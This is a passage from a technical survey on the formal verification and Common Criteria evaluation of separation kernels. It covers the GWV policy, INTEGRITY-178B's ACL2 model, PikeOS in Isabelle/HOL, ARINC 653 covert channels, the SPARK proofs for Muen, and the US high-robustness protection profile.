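Greve and colleagues derived three narrower properties from the theorem, and the names of two have become standard terms. The *exfiltration* property is that the running partition cannot affect a segment it has no permission to influence. The *infiltration* property is that no information from other partitions enters a partition's own segments while it runs. They checked these derivations with ACL2, a theorem prover based on the programming language Lisp. An analyst writes a model as a set of Lisp functions and guides the prover towards a proof, and ACL2 checks that each step follows.

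They also applied the separation theorem to an example in which a firewall is the only partition that can send data to a partition called *b*, and can do so through only one segment. Assuming that the firewall never puts sensitive data into that segment, they used the theorem to prove that *b* stays free of sensitive data for any number of steps. As with Rushby's censor, an analyst can prove the assumption about the firewall separately.

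The theorem does not cover start-up, so Greve and colleagues note that somebody has to show separately that the machine starts in a state that enforces *dia*. Neither *dia* nor *segs* can change while the machine runs, so the theorem does not apply to a kernel that creates partitions or alters permissions during operation.

### Criticism and revisions

Alves-Foss and Taylor (2004), in *An Analysis of the GWV Security Policy*, found several points that a certifier could misread. They learned from the policy's creators that "one step" could cover thousands of processor instructions. A step begins after the kernel has saved the previous partition's registers to memory. The kernel then loads the next partition's registers, lets that partition run until some event ends its turn, saves its registers and clears the processor. The theorem compares memory only at the boundaries between steps, called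 cut points. A partition could therefore write a secret to a device's memory and overwrite it before the next cut point without violating the theorem, even though the device might already have sent the secret.

The choice of *dia* caused another difficulty. On paper, an integrator could let a partition read two segments but allow only one of them to influence an output. An ordinary processor cannot enforce this, because once a program has loaded a value into a register, the hardware does not record where the value came from. Alves-Foss and Taylor therefore added a condition:

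```
If a ∈ segs(p), then segs(p) ⊆ dia(a).
```

Every segment of a partition may therefore influence every other segment of that partition, so the kernel cannot help a partition keep its own top secret data apart from its secret data. They advised integrators to treat segments in other partitions the same way and assume that anything a partition can read may end up in any segment it is allowed to write to.

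Alves-Foss and Taylor also pointed out that *dia* specifies where information may come from, but not which program may move it. Suppose a firewall reads raw data and writes a cleaned version to a release segment, while an untrusted audit program reads the same raw data to keep a log. The policy has to list the raw data as a permitted influence on the release segment, or the firewall could not work. But the raw data also belongs to the audit program's segments, so the theorem permits the audit program to copy it to the release segment uncleaned. They proved in ACL2 that this could happen. One remedy is to model each partition's code and saved registers as segments of their own. The audit program's code would then not be among the permitted influences on the release segment. Another is to include the partition's name in *dia*. Alves-Foss and Taylor regarded both changes as clarifications and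 wrote that GWV had no major flaws.

Noninterference is a definition of security older than GWV. One program does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can change what the second observes. Alves-Foss and Taylor report that GWV is at least as strong as a version of noninterference they adjusted to allow for segments that change by themselves, such as clocks.

van der Meyden (2010), in *Remarks on the GWV Firewall*, examined the firewall proof. It relied on an imaginary operation that "scrubs" a segment clean, and on six assumptions about this operation and about sensitive data. The original authors had shown that the assumptions did not contradict one another. van der Meyden showed that they nevertheless limited the proof to certain machines. For example, there had to be a possible state in which no segment held anything sensitive. He replaced them with one weaker assumption,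 that data derived only from non-sensitive data is itself not sensitive, and the firewall proof still went through.

He also questioned the claim by Greve and colleagues that their model allows data to arrive from outside at any time. Because *next* is a function, each state has exactly one successor, so the model can represent an incoming packet only if the state already contains the packet before it arrives. A modeller can arrange this by adding an unspecified part of the state that stands for future inputs.

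The survey by Zhao and colleagues lists later variants, including one from 2011 in which Tverdyshev added subjects and a restriction based on partition names. GWVr2 was the variant that mattered for INTEGRITY-178B.

### INTEGRITY-178B in ACL2

Richards (2010), in *Modeling and Security Analysis of a Commercial Real-Time Operating System Kernel*, describes the analysis that Rockwell Collins did for the evaluation. The company had already proved the original theorem for the AAMP7G, a processor with a separation kernel built into its hardware and a completely fixed schedule. In INTEGRITY-178B, however, what happened in one step could affect which program ran next, so the original theorem was not useful for analyzing it.

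GWVr2 replaces the fixed *dia* with a graph of dependencies. The modeller divides the machine's state into small elements. For each element, the graph lists all the elements that can influence its next value. Now imagine one copy of the kernel for every element, where each copy computes only that element and receives only the inputs that the graph lists for it. Richards calls this collection of copies *system\**. The theorem states that it produces the same result as the real system:

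```
system(state) = system*(graph, state)
```

If some influence were missing from the graph, one of the copies would lack an input it needed, and the two sides would differ for some state. The theorem therefore establishes that the graph is complete. However, Richards notes that a graph in which everything influences everything would satisfy the theorem trivially, so anyone who relies on the result also has to check whether the flows in the graph are acceptable.

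The team modelled the hardware-independent part of the kernel, which Green Hills had written in C. It represented the kernel's data as nested structures, like folders on a disk, and each C pointer as a path to a location in them. The Common Criteria do not accept source code as its own design description, so the ACL2 model served as the detailed design, and people had to compare it with the C code. To make this comparison easy, the team wrote macros that let ACL2 functions look like C, and aimed for one action in the model for each action in the code. A few constructs needed translation. For example, ACL2 has no loops, so the team turned the C code's loops into functions that call themselves.

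For each kernel function, the team also wrote a function that computes its dependency graph. Richards uses the removal of an item from a linked list as an example. Each item in such a list holds pointers to the next item and the previous one. Removing an item may change any of these pointers or the pointer to the start of the list, and the new values can come only from the old pointers and the function's two arguments. The team then proved two lemmas in ACL2:

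1. If two states agree on everything that the graph lists as an influence, the function gives the same new values in both. The graph therefore omits no input.
2. If one ignores every element that the graph lists as changeable, the state is identical before and after the function runs. The graph therefore omits no side effect.

The lemmas hold only under stated assumptions, for example that the item is in the list. GWVr2 follows from the lemmas with little further work.

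Nobody can know in advance which interrupts will occur or which calls applications will make to the kernel, so the model uses "oracles", unspecified functions that determine how many interrupts or calls occur in a step and of what type. The oracles take their values from an undefined part of the state, as van der Meyden's remark suggests. A proof that holds for every possible value covers any sequence of calls, including those of a hostile program. The model handles all of a step's interrupts before the step ends, regardless of when they arrived.

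| Part of the argument | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|
| The security policy (GWVr2) and the functional specification | ACL2 |
| The designs | ACL2, though some of the semiformal proofs were not machine-checked |
| Match between the ACL2 model and the C code | People, by comparing the two |
| Hardware-dependent C and assembly code | People, function by function |
| Secure state after start-up | Assumed in the proof, with separate evidence for the evaluators |

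The hardware-dependent layer is small, but the proof relies on it. The ACL2 model contains only the layer's interface and some properties that the code behind it should have. To justify these properties, reviewers read all of the layer's C and assembly code. They compared each function with a list of good practices from NIAP, such as avoiding pointer arithmetic, and recorded a justification for each item. Richards does not list what the layer does, but code that sets up a processor's memory protection is specific to that processor, so at least part of the kernel's memory separation probably depends on this manual review.

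The division let Green Hills reuse the proofs on other processors and review only the hardware layer again. It also means that if there were a mistake in comparing the model with the C code, every ACL2 proof would still be valid but would no longer apply to the actual kernel. A compiler error would have the same effect, because the model was compared only with the source code.

### PikeOS in Isabelle/HOL

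The European research project EURO-MILS produced formal models of PikeOS in a different prover, Isabelle/HOL. Like ACL2, Isabelle/HOL checks proofs that a person guides, but its logic is more expressive. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, the project worked in two stages. In 2014, Verbeek and colleagues published a general model of a separation kernel called CISK (Controlled Interruptible Separation Kernel). It includes interrupts and the switches between partitions, which simpler models leave out. In 2015, they added the details of PikeOS's programming interface to this model, covering memory, ports, events, file services and communication between partitions.

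They proved information flow security for the resulting specification, aiming to support certification of PikeOS up to EAL6. SYSGO's 2022 EAL5+ certificate covers no formal policy model, so it is not evidence that the German evaluators accepted this one.

The EURO-MILS specification describes what each PikeOS call should do, whereas the ACL2 model of INTEGRITY-178B follows the C code almost line by line. A reviewer who wanted to apply the EURO-MILS result to the running kernel would therefore have to show much more about how the code matches the model. An error in PikeOS's code could violate the specification without affecting the proof. In separate work published in 2011, Baumann and colleagues used formal assertions about each kernel function to show that memory accesses in PikeOS preserve the division of memory between partitions. This covers memory separation, but not every way in which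 information can pass through a kernel call.

The EURO-MILS approach helps an integrator because a proof about the specification can expose flaws in the design of the kernel's interface before anyone examines the code. PikeOS applications use the kernel through that interface, and any correct implementation of it would contain the same flaws.

### Flaws in the ARINC 653 interface

Yongwang Zhao and his colleagues found flaws of this sort in ARINC 653, a widely used avionics standard for the interface between a kernel and its applications. The standard describes 57 services in more than a hundred pages of prose, and vendors now sell kernels that follow it for security as well as safety. *Reasoning About Information Flow Security of Separation Kernels with Channel-based Communication* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2015) models the standard's communication services in Isabelle/HOL. While trying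 to prove these services secure, the researchers found the flaws, which could leak information, and confirmed them in two open-source kernels.

Zhao, Sanán and colleagues extended the work in *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017) using refinement, in which an analyst proves a property for a simple model, then adds detail in stages and shows at each stage that the property still holds. Their first model covers initialisation, the scheduling of partitions, and communication between partitions. The second adds the processes inside each partition and the services that manage them. Most of the first proof still applies, and only the new data and operations need further proofs.

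The proof had to establish two main conditions for each kernel operation. If the policy does not let partition A send information to partition B, an operation by A must leave everything that B can observe unchanged. If the policy permits it, the effect on B may depend only on what A and B could observe before the operation. Noninterference for the whole system follows from such conditions on single operations, so the analyst never has to reason about long sequences of calls.

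An ordinary service can fail such a test. Suppose the policy lets A send messages to B through a queue but does not let B send anything back, and the kernel returns an error to A when the queue is full. B can then signal to A by choosing whether to empty the queue, because A can read an error as 1 and success as 0. The error code is useful to programmers, but it creates a channel in the forbidden direction. The analyst would find the problem when trying to prove that B's "receive" operation leaves A's view unchanged. The designer could remove the channel by no longer telling A that the queue is full, but A would then not know whether its message had arrived.

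Zhao and colleagues then compared their model with the source code of three kernels: VxWorks 653, a commercial product, and the open-source kernels XtratuM and POK. They found six covert channels in the standard and these kernels, four of which they had not reported in their earlier work, and proposed a fix for each. The comparison was a human review, as it had been for INTEGRITY-178B.

The study did not include PikeOS, INTEGRITY-178B or Muen, so the six channels are not evidence of flaws in those kernels. But the flaws had remained in a published standard and in working products until someone attempted a proof, which shows why a careful reading of the interface is not enough. The proof assumes a single processor core and a kernel that finishes each operation without interruption, so it does not cover a kernel that handles calls on several cores at once.

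## What has been proved about Muen

codelabs has proved that the source code of Muen's kernel contains no run-time errors, such as overflows. A group of researchers in India has separately proved that an earlier version of the kernel keeps its subjects apart and follows its schedule, provided that the tables generated for each system meet certain conditions. The second result is closer to what users of a separation kernel need, but it has gaps of its own.

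### How SPARK turns possible failures into conditions

SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada. A tool called GNATprove finds every operation in a SPARK program that could fail at run time, such as a division, an addition that might overflow or an array lookup. For each one it generates a verification condition, a logical statement that, if true, guarantees that the operation cannot fail for any input. Automated provers such as Z3 then try to prove, or "discharge", the condition.

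Some features of Ada make programs too hard to analyse in this way, so SPARK leaves them out. *Muen*, the master's thesis that introduced the kernel (Buerki and Rueegsegger, 2013), lists pointers, recursion, exceptions and dynamic memory allocation among the omissions. SPARK now allows pointers under strict ownership rules, according to *Applying SPARK in Practice*, a guide from AdaCore, the company that develops the SPARK tools.

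The earlier example with Linux, its monitor, a filter and a network driver can show how a condition arises. Suppose these four subjects have the numbers 0 to 3. The following code is an invented, simplified version of the step in which the kernel adds a device's interrupt to the recipient's pending list. The number 4 means that an interrupt has no recipient:

```
type Recipient is range 0 .. 4;
subtype Subject is Recipient range 0 .. 3;

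Pending : array (Subject) of Interrupt_List;

R := Routing (Device).Target;
Add (Pending (R), Routing (Device).Interrupt);
```

The array `Pending` has one list per subject, so its index must be from 0 to 3. But `R` can be anything from 0 to 4. GNATprove therefore generates this condition for the last line:

```
0 ≤ R ≤ 4   →   0 ≤ R ≤ 3
```

The condition is false when `R` is 4, so no prover can discharge it. If the program ran anyway with Ada's run-time checks switched off, the kernel would write past the end of the array and damage whatever data came next in memory. The developer can prevent this by putting the last line inside a test, `if R in Subject then ... end if`. The result of the test then becomes a further assumption:

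```
(0 ≤ R ≤ 4) ∧ (0 ≤ R ≤ 3)   →   0 ≤ R ≤ 3
```

This is true for every value of `R`, and the prover discharges it at once.

Rueegsegger and Buerki explain that in the real kernel, the toolchain generates ranges like these from the policy. An integrator who adds a fifth subject therefore changes some of the conditions and has to run GNATprove again to be sure the result still holds.

The conditions can all be true even if the kernel behaves incorrectly. For example, if the routing table wrongly sends the network card's interrupts to the filter (subject 2) instead of the driver (subject 3), every condition is still true because both numbers are in range.

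AdaCore also excludes one run-time error from GNATprove's guarantee, Storage_Error, which Ada raises when a program runs out of memory. Muen's kernel does not allocate memory while it runs, but it does need stack space, and someone has to establish by other means that there is enough.

### Muen's place on SPARK's scale

AdaCore divides the use of SPARK into five levels, each of which includes the ones before it.

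| Level | What the developer establishes | In the interrupt example |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code follows SPARK's rules | The code uses no forbidden feature |
| Bronze | The program never reads uninitialised data, and uses global data only as intended | `R` has a value before the kernel uses it |
| Silver | The program has no run-time errors | The index is always from 0 to 3 |
| Gold | The program also has certain key safety or security properties | For instance, an interrupt changes only the recipient's list |
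| Platinum | The program meets all its functional requirements | The kernel handles every interrupt exactly as specified |

Muen has been proved free of run-time errors, which puts it at silver level. This is valuable for a kernel because an attacker who controls a subject often tries to take over the kernel by giving it a number that makes it write outside an array. The proof shows that no number can make Muen do this, as long as the compiled program behaves like the source code.

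AdaCore recommends silver as the default target for critical software, and gold for code that must guarantee specific security properties. It describes platinum as rare because of its cost. Isolation is the security property a separation kernel exists to provide, so a proof of it would belong at gold or above.

### From the thesis to the present code

Buerki and Rueegsegger wrote the first version of Muen in SPARK 2005, where developers put the information for the proof tools in special comments that an ordinary Ada compiler ignores. According to AdaCore, the kernel had fewer than 3,000 lines of SPARK and about 300 lines of assembly. Writing the SPARK part and proving it free of run-time errors took eight person-months, though AdaCore added that the kernel was not yet considered ready for production.

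The developers later moved the code to SPARK 2014. In 2019, someone asked on the project's mailing list for academic papers or third-party reports supporting the claim about run-time errors. Adrian (2019), one of the developers, pointed to the thesis and said that work on functional properties was continuing. He did not mention any third-party report. But outsiders can check the result themselves, because codelabs publishes the source code and the proof tools are available.

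Rueegsegger and Buerki give the following results for version 1.1 of the kernel, from April 2024. Flow analysis, the simpler of GNATprove's two methods, tracks which variables the code reads and writes, without considering their values.

| Kind of check | Total | Flow analysis | Provers | Justified by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data dependencies | 144 | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow dependencies | 92 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
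| Initialisation | 233 | 227 | 0 | 6 |
| Non-aliasing | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Run-time errors | 223 | 0 | 222 | 1 |
| Functional contracts | 69 | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| Published total | 765 | 467 | 291 | 7 |

The published total is two more than the sum of the rows. No check remains unproved, but seven depend on a person's judgement. When GNATprove cannot confirm a check that the developer believes is true, the developer can record a justification in the source code, and the tool then accepts the check. AdaCore gives the example of a counter that cannot overflow because the system always restarts first. Six of Muen's justifications concern initialisation. The seventh concerns a run-time error, so the tools have proved 222 of the 223 run-time checks, and a reviewer has to decide whether to accept the argument for the remaining one.

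The 69 functional contracts specify what particular pieces of code should do, so parts of the kernel go beyond the silver level. The developers are still working on proofs of more complicated properties, for which they export conditions from GNATprove to Isabelle, the prover that the EURO-MILS project used for PikeOS. They connect the two tools with "ghost code", which exists only for the proof and does not affect the running program.

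### One proof for many configurations

In *Verification of a Generative Separation Kernel* (2020), Haque, D'Souza and colleagues set out to prove that version 0.7 of Muen separates its subjects correctly. They worked at the Indian Institute of Science and an Indian defence laboratory.

The researchers' main difficulty was that the toolchain fills in a template to make a different kernel for every system, so a proof about one system would not apply to the next. They proved the template correct for all tables that meet certain conditions, then wrote a tool that checks those conditions for a particular system. They call this method conditional parametric refinement. Verifying each generated system separately would have meant starting again each time. Verifying the toolchain itself would have meant dealing with about 41,000 lines of code with little internal structure, compared with about 3,000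 for the kernel template.

The introductory example is a small program that stores a set of numbers from 0 to 3. It has four true-or-false cells, *S*, and a table, *T*, that gives each number its cell. The program adds *x* to the set by setting *S*[*T*[*x*]] to true, and checks whether *x* is in the set by reading the same cell.

With the table [1, 2, 3, 0], each number has its own cell and the program works. With [1, 1, 3, 0], the numbers 0 and 1 share a cell, so adding 0 to the set would also appear to add 1. An analyst can prove once that the program is correct for every table without duplicates. After that, checking a new table only requires looking for duplicates.

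In Muen, page tables take the place of *T*, and physical memory takes the place of the cells. The full method has four steps:

1. The analyst writes a program that represents the template and the processor it runs on, leaving the page tables, schedule and other generated values as blanks, or parameters.
2. The analyst writes a second, simpler program that specifies how the system should behave. It has parameters too.
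3. The analyst finds a condition *R* on the parameters, and proves that the first program behaves like the second whenever *R* is true.
4. For each new configuration, a tool checks whether the values generated by Muen satisfy *R*. If they do, the general proof applies to that configuration.

For the first step, Haque and colleagues had to represent Intel's virtualisation hardware in software. For example, they turned each core's timer into a 64-bit variable and each special processor instruction into a procedure that changes such variables. The resulting program had 1,914 lines.

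The 793-line specification in the second step gives each subject a separate computer with its own processor and memory. Channels are the only memory that subjects share. A supervisor delivers interrupts and lets each subject run at its scheduled times, and there is no kernel. This design closely resembles the physically distributed system in Rushby's criterion.

### Proving that the two programs match

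The third step depends on a precise statement of what it means for the two programs to be in matching states. Let VMem_s(*a*) be the contents of address *a* on subject *s*'s own computer in the specification. In the real system, the page tables translate *a* into a physical address, ptab_s(*a*), and PMem is the physical memory. The central requirement is that both hold the same value:

```
VMem_s(a) = PMem( ptab_s(a) )    for every subject s and valid address a
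```

The registers, the position in the schedule and the pending interrupts must match as well. The researchers then had to prove two things:

```
Start-up:         If R is true, the states match after both programs start.

Every operation:  If R is true and the states match, then after both programs
                  perform the same operation, they give the same output
                  and their states match again.
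```

The three kinds of operation are starting the system, executing one instruction on one core, and handling an event such as a timer tick or an interrupt. Since the states match at the start and every operation preserves the match, they match after any sequence of operations.

Suppose Linux writes the number 7 to one of its addresses. In the specification, this changes only the memory of Linux's own computer. In the real system, it changes one location in the shared physical memory. The states still match afterwards only if no address of the filter or the driver leads to that location. This has to be part of *R*. The longer version of the paper by Haque and colleagues divides *R* into five main conditions:

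| Condition | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Two addresses never lead to the same physical memory, unless the policy declares a channel there | Linux could overwrite the filter's memory |
| The permissions in the page tables match the policy | The filter could write to a channel it should only read, and so send data back to Linux |
| Addresses that the policy does not assign lead nowhere | Linux could reach memory that belongs to nobody or to the kernel |
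| Memory has the specified contents at the start | The filter could begin with altered code |
| The schedule and the kernel's other tables match the policy | The driver could receive part of the filter's time |

The first condition also made the proof feasible. Real page tables are far too large for an automated prover to examine entry by entry. The proof required only that no two addresses led to the same place, so it did not depend on where each one led.

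To carry out the proof, the researchers combined both programs into one SPARK program and stated the matching requirements as conditions on it. GNATprove and its provers could prove these conditions only after the researchers split the harder operations into cases, with eight for the timer tick and five for interrupts. The combined program had 13,970 lines of code, including comments and code repeated for different cases, plus 6,214 lines of annotations for the provers.

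The whole project took an estimated three to four person-years, about five times as long as writing the first version of the kernel and proving it free of run-time errors. It took this long partly because Muen's designers did not have this proof in mind.

Haque and colleagues use this result to derive the exfiltration and infiltration security properties that Greve and colleagues had named, and to show that a subject's state does not change while the subject is inactive.

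### What the checks found

For the fourth step, the researchers' tool uses the list of memory blocks that Muen produces while building a system. It checks that blocks do not overlap without permission, that the page tables agree with the list, and that the tables contain no other active entries. Checking addresses one by one would take days, because a subject can have up to 2^48 of them.

Haque and colleagues ran the tool on 16 configurations. Nine were demonstration systems from the Muen project, and the researchers wrote the other seven to imitate a system that handles several levels of classified data. The largest configuration they describe in detail had 16 subjects and four processor cores. The average check took 5.6 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor.

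The general proof found no major problem in the template, but three of the 16 configurations failed the check, all from version 0.9 of Muen. That version's toolchain created regions of shared memory that the policy did not declare. The tool accepts read-only sharing, so the regions it flagged were potential channels. The researchers used these configurations to test whether their tool could detect faults, and they did not demonstrate a leak. Still, an official who approved such a system after reading only its policy would not have known that the regions existed.

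Three of the 16 configurations failed and 13 passed. However, the introduction to the conference paper gives 16 successful proofs and the longer version gives 12, so the exact number is uncertain. The Muen developers were interested in including the tool in their distribution, and the researchers updated it for version 0.9 and gave it to them.

### What the proof does not cover

The theorem applies to a system only if it behaves like the model, and there are several important differences.

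The model treats each operation as finishing before the next one begins. On a multicore machine, several cores can run kernel code at once and use shared variables, such as the one that records when the current major frame started. The proof therefore doesn't rule out errors that appear only when two cores access such a variable at the same time, and such an error could violate separation. Haque and colleagues say they ignored concurrency and left it for future work.

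None of the three kinds of operation represents a device that writes directly to memory, so the proof does not cover the IOMMU tables. A system could pass every check on its page tables and still let a network card overwrite the kernel.

The specification also assumes that the whole system halts when a subject tries to use an invalid address. In the earlier example, the kernel instead passed control to the Linux monitor, and the filter and driver kept running. The proof does not cover what the kernel does after such an attempt, which is when an attacker is most likely to be active.

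Finally, the kernel's scheduler has changed since version 0.7, which ran one subject in each minor frame. In version 1.1, several subjects can share a minor frame. Somebody would have to model this scheduler and prove it correct before the theorem could apply to the current kernel. The ARM64 version would also need a new model of the processor.

Gaps of this kind can hide real errors. The small kernel seL4 has had a proof of full functional correctness since 2009, but the proof does not cover configurations with Intel virtualisation. The seL4 release notes (2025) report a fix for a defect that let programs crash the kernel in those configurations.

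### What remains trusted

Both proofs are about source code or a model of it, so anyone who relies on them also has to trust the following parts of the system:

- **Assembly code.** After every trap or interrupt from a subject, the processor enters the kernel through a routine written in assembly. GNATprove does not analyse this routine. If it saved a register in the wrong place, one subject could receive another's data, and all 765 checks would still succeed.
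- **The compiler and the proof tools.** A compiler error could introduce a fault that is not in the source code. AdaCore notes that developers often use a silver-level proof to justify compiling without run-time checks, which makes the program faster. The finished program then has no checks that might catch such a fault. An error in GNATprove or one of the provers could also make a false condition appear true.
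- **The processor.** Haque and colleagues assume that page tables and virtualisation instructions work as they modelled them from Intel's manual. They also assume that the time counters on all cores agree when scheduling begins.
- **Firmware and the boot loader.** Neither proof covers what happens before the kernel starts.
- **The policy and its tools.** The run-time error proof does not show that the toolchain generates the right tables. The checking tool of Haque and colleagues reduces this problem, but only for the tables it examines, and users then have to trust the checking tool. Muen's Tau0 provides a further check on page tables.

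AdaCore called Muen a "formally verified" kernel in the subheading of its press release *Muen Separation Kernel Lays Open Source Foundation for High-Assurance Software Components* (2013). In the text below, it claimed only the absence of run-time errors and said that proofs of functional correctness would follow. The table compares the broader claim with the two proofs.

| What a user might expect "formally verified" to mean | codelabs' proof, version 1.1 | Haque and colleagues' proof, version 0.7 |
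|---|---|---|
| The kernel's SPARK code has no run-time errors | Yes, with one check justified by hand | Not the aim of the proof |
| The kernel follows the schedule and delivers interrupts correctly | No general proof; 69 functional contracts | Yes, if operations happen one at a time |
| Page tables keep subjects apart | No | Yes, for configurations that pass the check |
| IOMMU tables confine devices | No | No |
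| The kernel works correctly when several cores run it at once | No | No |
| The compiled program matches the source code | No | No |
| The policy permits only what the integrator intended | No | No |

codelabs makes a narrower claim on Muen's project page, that the kernel has no run-time errors "at the source code level", and the evidence supports this apart from the one manual justification. A claim that the current kernel provably isolates its subjects would need a new version of the Haque proof that included the present scheduler, concurrent cores and the IOMMU.

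## What the US protection profile demanded and how INTEGRITY-178B was evaluated

Outsiders can rerun codelabs' proof because Muen's source code is public. INTEGRITY-178B is a closed product, so its buyers have to rely on what the evaluators examined. The SKPP determined most of what they examined, since it specifies which documents, code and tests a developer must supply and what the evaluators must do with them.

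### Writing the profile

In 2003, the NSA held a series of planning meetings about separation kernels, then assigned three people from the Naval Postgraduate School and one from MITRE to write the profile. It gave them an unpublished skeleton by members of The Open Group, an industry consortium, to start from. The work took four years, which Levin and colleagues attribute mainly to how much of it was new to the Common Criteria. The US government had not approved any earlier profile for a high-robustness product. The NSA had manuals for writing profiles at basic and medium robustness, but none for high robustness.

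In April 2006, when the profile was still a draft, *High Robustness Requirements in a Common Criteria Protection Profile* by Nguyen, Levin and Irvine described high robustness as suitable for protecting valuable data against extremely sophisticated and well-funded attackers. A high EAL does not guarantee high robustness. Levin and colleagues explain that a product could meet every EAL7 requirement and still fall short because the evaluation left out its hardware.

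The team built the list of evidence requirements in three steps:

1. It started with the EAL6 package.
2. It added stricter components from EAL7. For instance, EAL6 required the developer's tests to reach down to the low-level design, whereas EAL7 required them to reach down to the source code. The team chose the EAL7 version.
3. It wrote new requirements for matters that the Common Criteria did not cover, such as start-up and mass-produced hardware.

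The finished text is the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007), from the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate. It contains 36 assurance components, 19 of them new or reworded.

A profile needs its own evaluation before developers can use it. The commercial laboratory COACT began evaluating this one in December 2006, and NIAP certified it in July 2007. COACT had to establish that the requirements were coherent, technically sound and justified by the stated threats. NIAP officials checked COACT's work, and NIAP's *Validation Report Separation Kernel Protection Profile 1.03* (2007) called the profile a very good set of requirements for particular types of high-assurance application. It also said the profile was not intended for general-purpose operating systems, although one could run on top of a separation kernel. The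 US scheme has since withdrawn the profile.

### From the policy to the source code

Most of the design evidence is a series of increasingly detailed descriptions of the same kernel. The developer has to show that each agrees with the one before it.

| Description | Form | Link to the previous description |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the security policy | Formal | None |
| Specification of the kernel's interface | One semiformal version and one formal version | Semiformal demonstration for the first version, formal proof for the second |
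| High-level design, divided into subsystems | Semiformal | Semiformal demonstration |
| Low-level design, divided into modules | Semiformal | Semiformal demonstration |
| Source code | Programming language | Demonstration that the code implements the design correctly and completely |

Suppose a kernel has a call for sending packets over a connection, and the policy lets only the filter use the connection to the network driver. The policy model contains this rule in general form. The interface specification lists the call's parameters, its effects and every error it can return. The high-level design identifies the subsystem that handles connections. The low-level design describes the module that checks permissions, in enough detail that two programmers working from it would write code that does the same thing.

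If the low-level design checks only which partition a call comes from, and not which subject inside the partition made it, a logging program in the filter's partition could also send packets. Tests might miss this flaw if nobody tried a second subject. A careful comparison of the two designs should reveal it, because the high-level design includes a check that the low-level design lacks.

The evaluators must decide whether the interface specification and both designs accurately and completely represent the security requirements. The Information Assurance Directorate requires them to verify only a selection of the formal proofs. For INTEGRITY-178B, Zhao and colleagues report that the formal model and proofs went directly to the evaluation team. ACL2 had already checked most of those proofs, so the evaluators' judgement mattered more for what it had not checked, such as the match between the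 model and the C code.

The SKPP takes its requirement for a formal interface specification from EAL7, but it requires only a semiformal high-level design, whereas EAL7 requires a formal one.

Developers must also hand over the complete source code and the tools for compiling it. The evaluators compile the code themselves and check that the result is identical to the program they test. This prevents a developer from showing the evaluators one version of the code and giving them a program built from another. The check would not reveal a compiler error, because the evaluators use the developer's compiler.

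The profile also requires the developer to divide the kernel into modules and arrange them in layers, with calls normally going from higher layers to lower ones. Each module may have only the access to kernel data that it needs. The developer must justify any unused code and any module that has nothing to do with security. The evaluators examine a sample of the modules in detail and must confirm that the modules are simple enough to analyse. They have to use their judgement, because the requirement sets no numerical limit on size or complexity.

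A separate architectural document explains why programs cannot bypass the kernel or tamper with it. It also gives upper limits for the memory and processor time that the kernel itself uses. The integrator needs these limits to plan the schedule. They also matter for security, because a kernel call with no time limit would let one partition delay the others.

### Tests of the kernel

The developer must test every external interface of the kernel completely and show that the tests are enough to check both the designs and the source code. The test documents must contain the plans, procedures, and expected and actual results. Evaluators then run all of the developer's tests and add some of their own.

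The evaluators also test the user instructions. They repeat the installation and configuration procedures using only the documents a customer would receive, and they check whether an administrator who understood those documents could reasonably notice that the kernel was running in an insecure configuration. This matters for a separation kernel because a badly configured system may work well for its users while letting data through a connection that should not exist.

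### Start-up and the tools around the kernel

The Common Criteria applied security requirements to the part of a product that enforces its policy. In a separation kernel, that part depends on programs that finish running before it starts. A configuration tool turns the integrator's description into data, a loading tool transfers this data and the kernel to the target machine, and an initialisation program starts the kernel. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the team wrote new requirements for these programs because the kernel could not enforce the right policy without them.

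Another reason for the start-up requirements was that the Common Criteria assumed an administrator would help put the product into a secure state, but a kernel inside an aircraft or a radio often has to start without anyone present. The SKPP therefore requires the initialisation program to check the integrity of the kernel's code and data first. The program must either complete the start-up or halt the machine. Afterwards, it must not be able to interfere with the kernel, and no other program may be able to take its place.

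The Information Assurance Directorate points out that the kernel can determine only whether it is in *a* secure state. Whether that is the *intended* state also depends on the three programs. For example, if the loading tool transferred last year's configuration, the kernel could correctly enforce permissions that the integrator had since removed.

The evaluators have to run all of the developer's initialisation tests and carry out independent ones. For INTEGRITY-178B, this evidence filled a gap in the formal proof, which assumed that the machine was in a secure state after start-up.

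The configuration tool has to translate the integrator's readable description into the kernel's format and back without changing its meaning. The translation back lets the integrator check what the kernel will receive. In the filter example, if the data came back showing a direct connection from Linux to the driver, the integrator could catch the mistake before installing the system. The tool also puts a cryptographic seal on the data so that later changes can be detected. Evaluators must determine that the output accurately represents what the integrator intended.

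However, the directorate accepts informal design documents for all three programs, with only as much detail as a high-level design. An error in the configuration tool could give a program access to another partition's memory, just as an error in the kernel could, but the evidence about the tool is much weaker. According to the profile's rationale, the mechanisms for generating configurations need developmental assurance in keeping with the rest of the product, but the actual requirements hardly achieve this.

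### Evidence about the hardware

High robustness requires the evaluated product to include its hardware, but a kernel developer normally buys the processor from another company. Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2006 that the team had not yet solved this problem. Hardware manufacturers generally did not share their design documents with customers, so a kernel developer could not give them to an evaluator. An attacker might also tamper with hardware intended for a particular system. Forbidding hardware upgrades after the design was set would reduce that danger but would be prohibitively expensive.

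The final profile introduced a class of requirements called platform assurance, which applies to mass-produced parts from other companies. It replaces evidence about a part's internal design with evidence about its interfaces and behaviour. The class has five components:

| Component | What the developer supplies | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| Platform definition | The permitted types of parts, the rules for combining them, and an analysis of how they affect the kernel | Check that the definition is complete and that the tested machines follow it |
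| Platform specification | Complete descriptions of the hardware interfaces, including those the kernel does not use | Check the descriptions |
| Conformance testing | Acceptance tests for each type of part, including every security feature the kernel relies on | Verify that somebody followed the test procedure for the parts in the tested machines |
| Security testing | Tests of the external interfaces and of the internal ones the kernel uses | Observe the tests and verify the results |
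| Vulnerability assessment | An analysis that includes attacks through these interfaces | Consider the same interfaces in their own analysis |

For example, a kernel relies on the processor to block writes to memory that a program has no permission to use. The analysis has to identify this feature, and the acceptance tests have to exercise it. Some security tests may need to run directly on the hardware, without the kernel, because the kernel might otherwise block a dangerous request before it reached the mechanism being tested.

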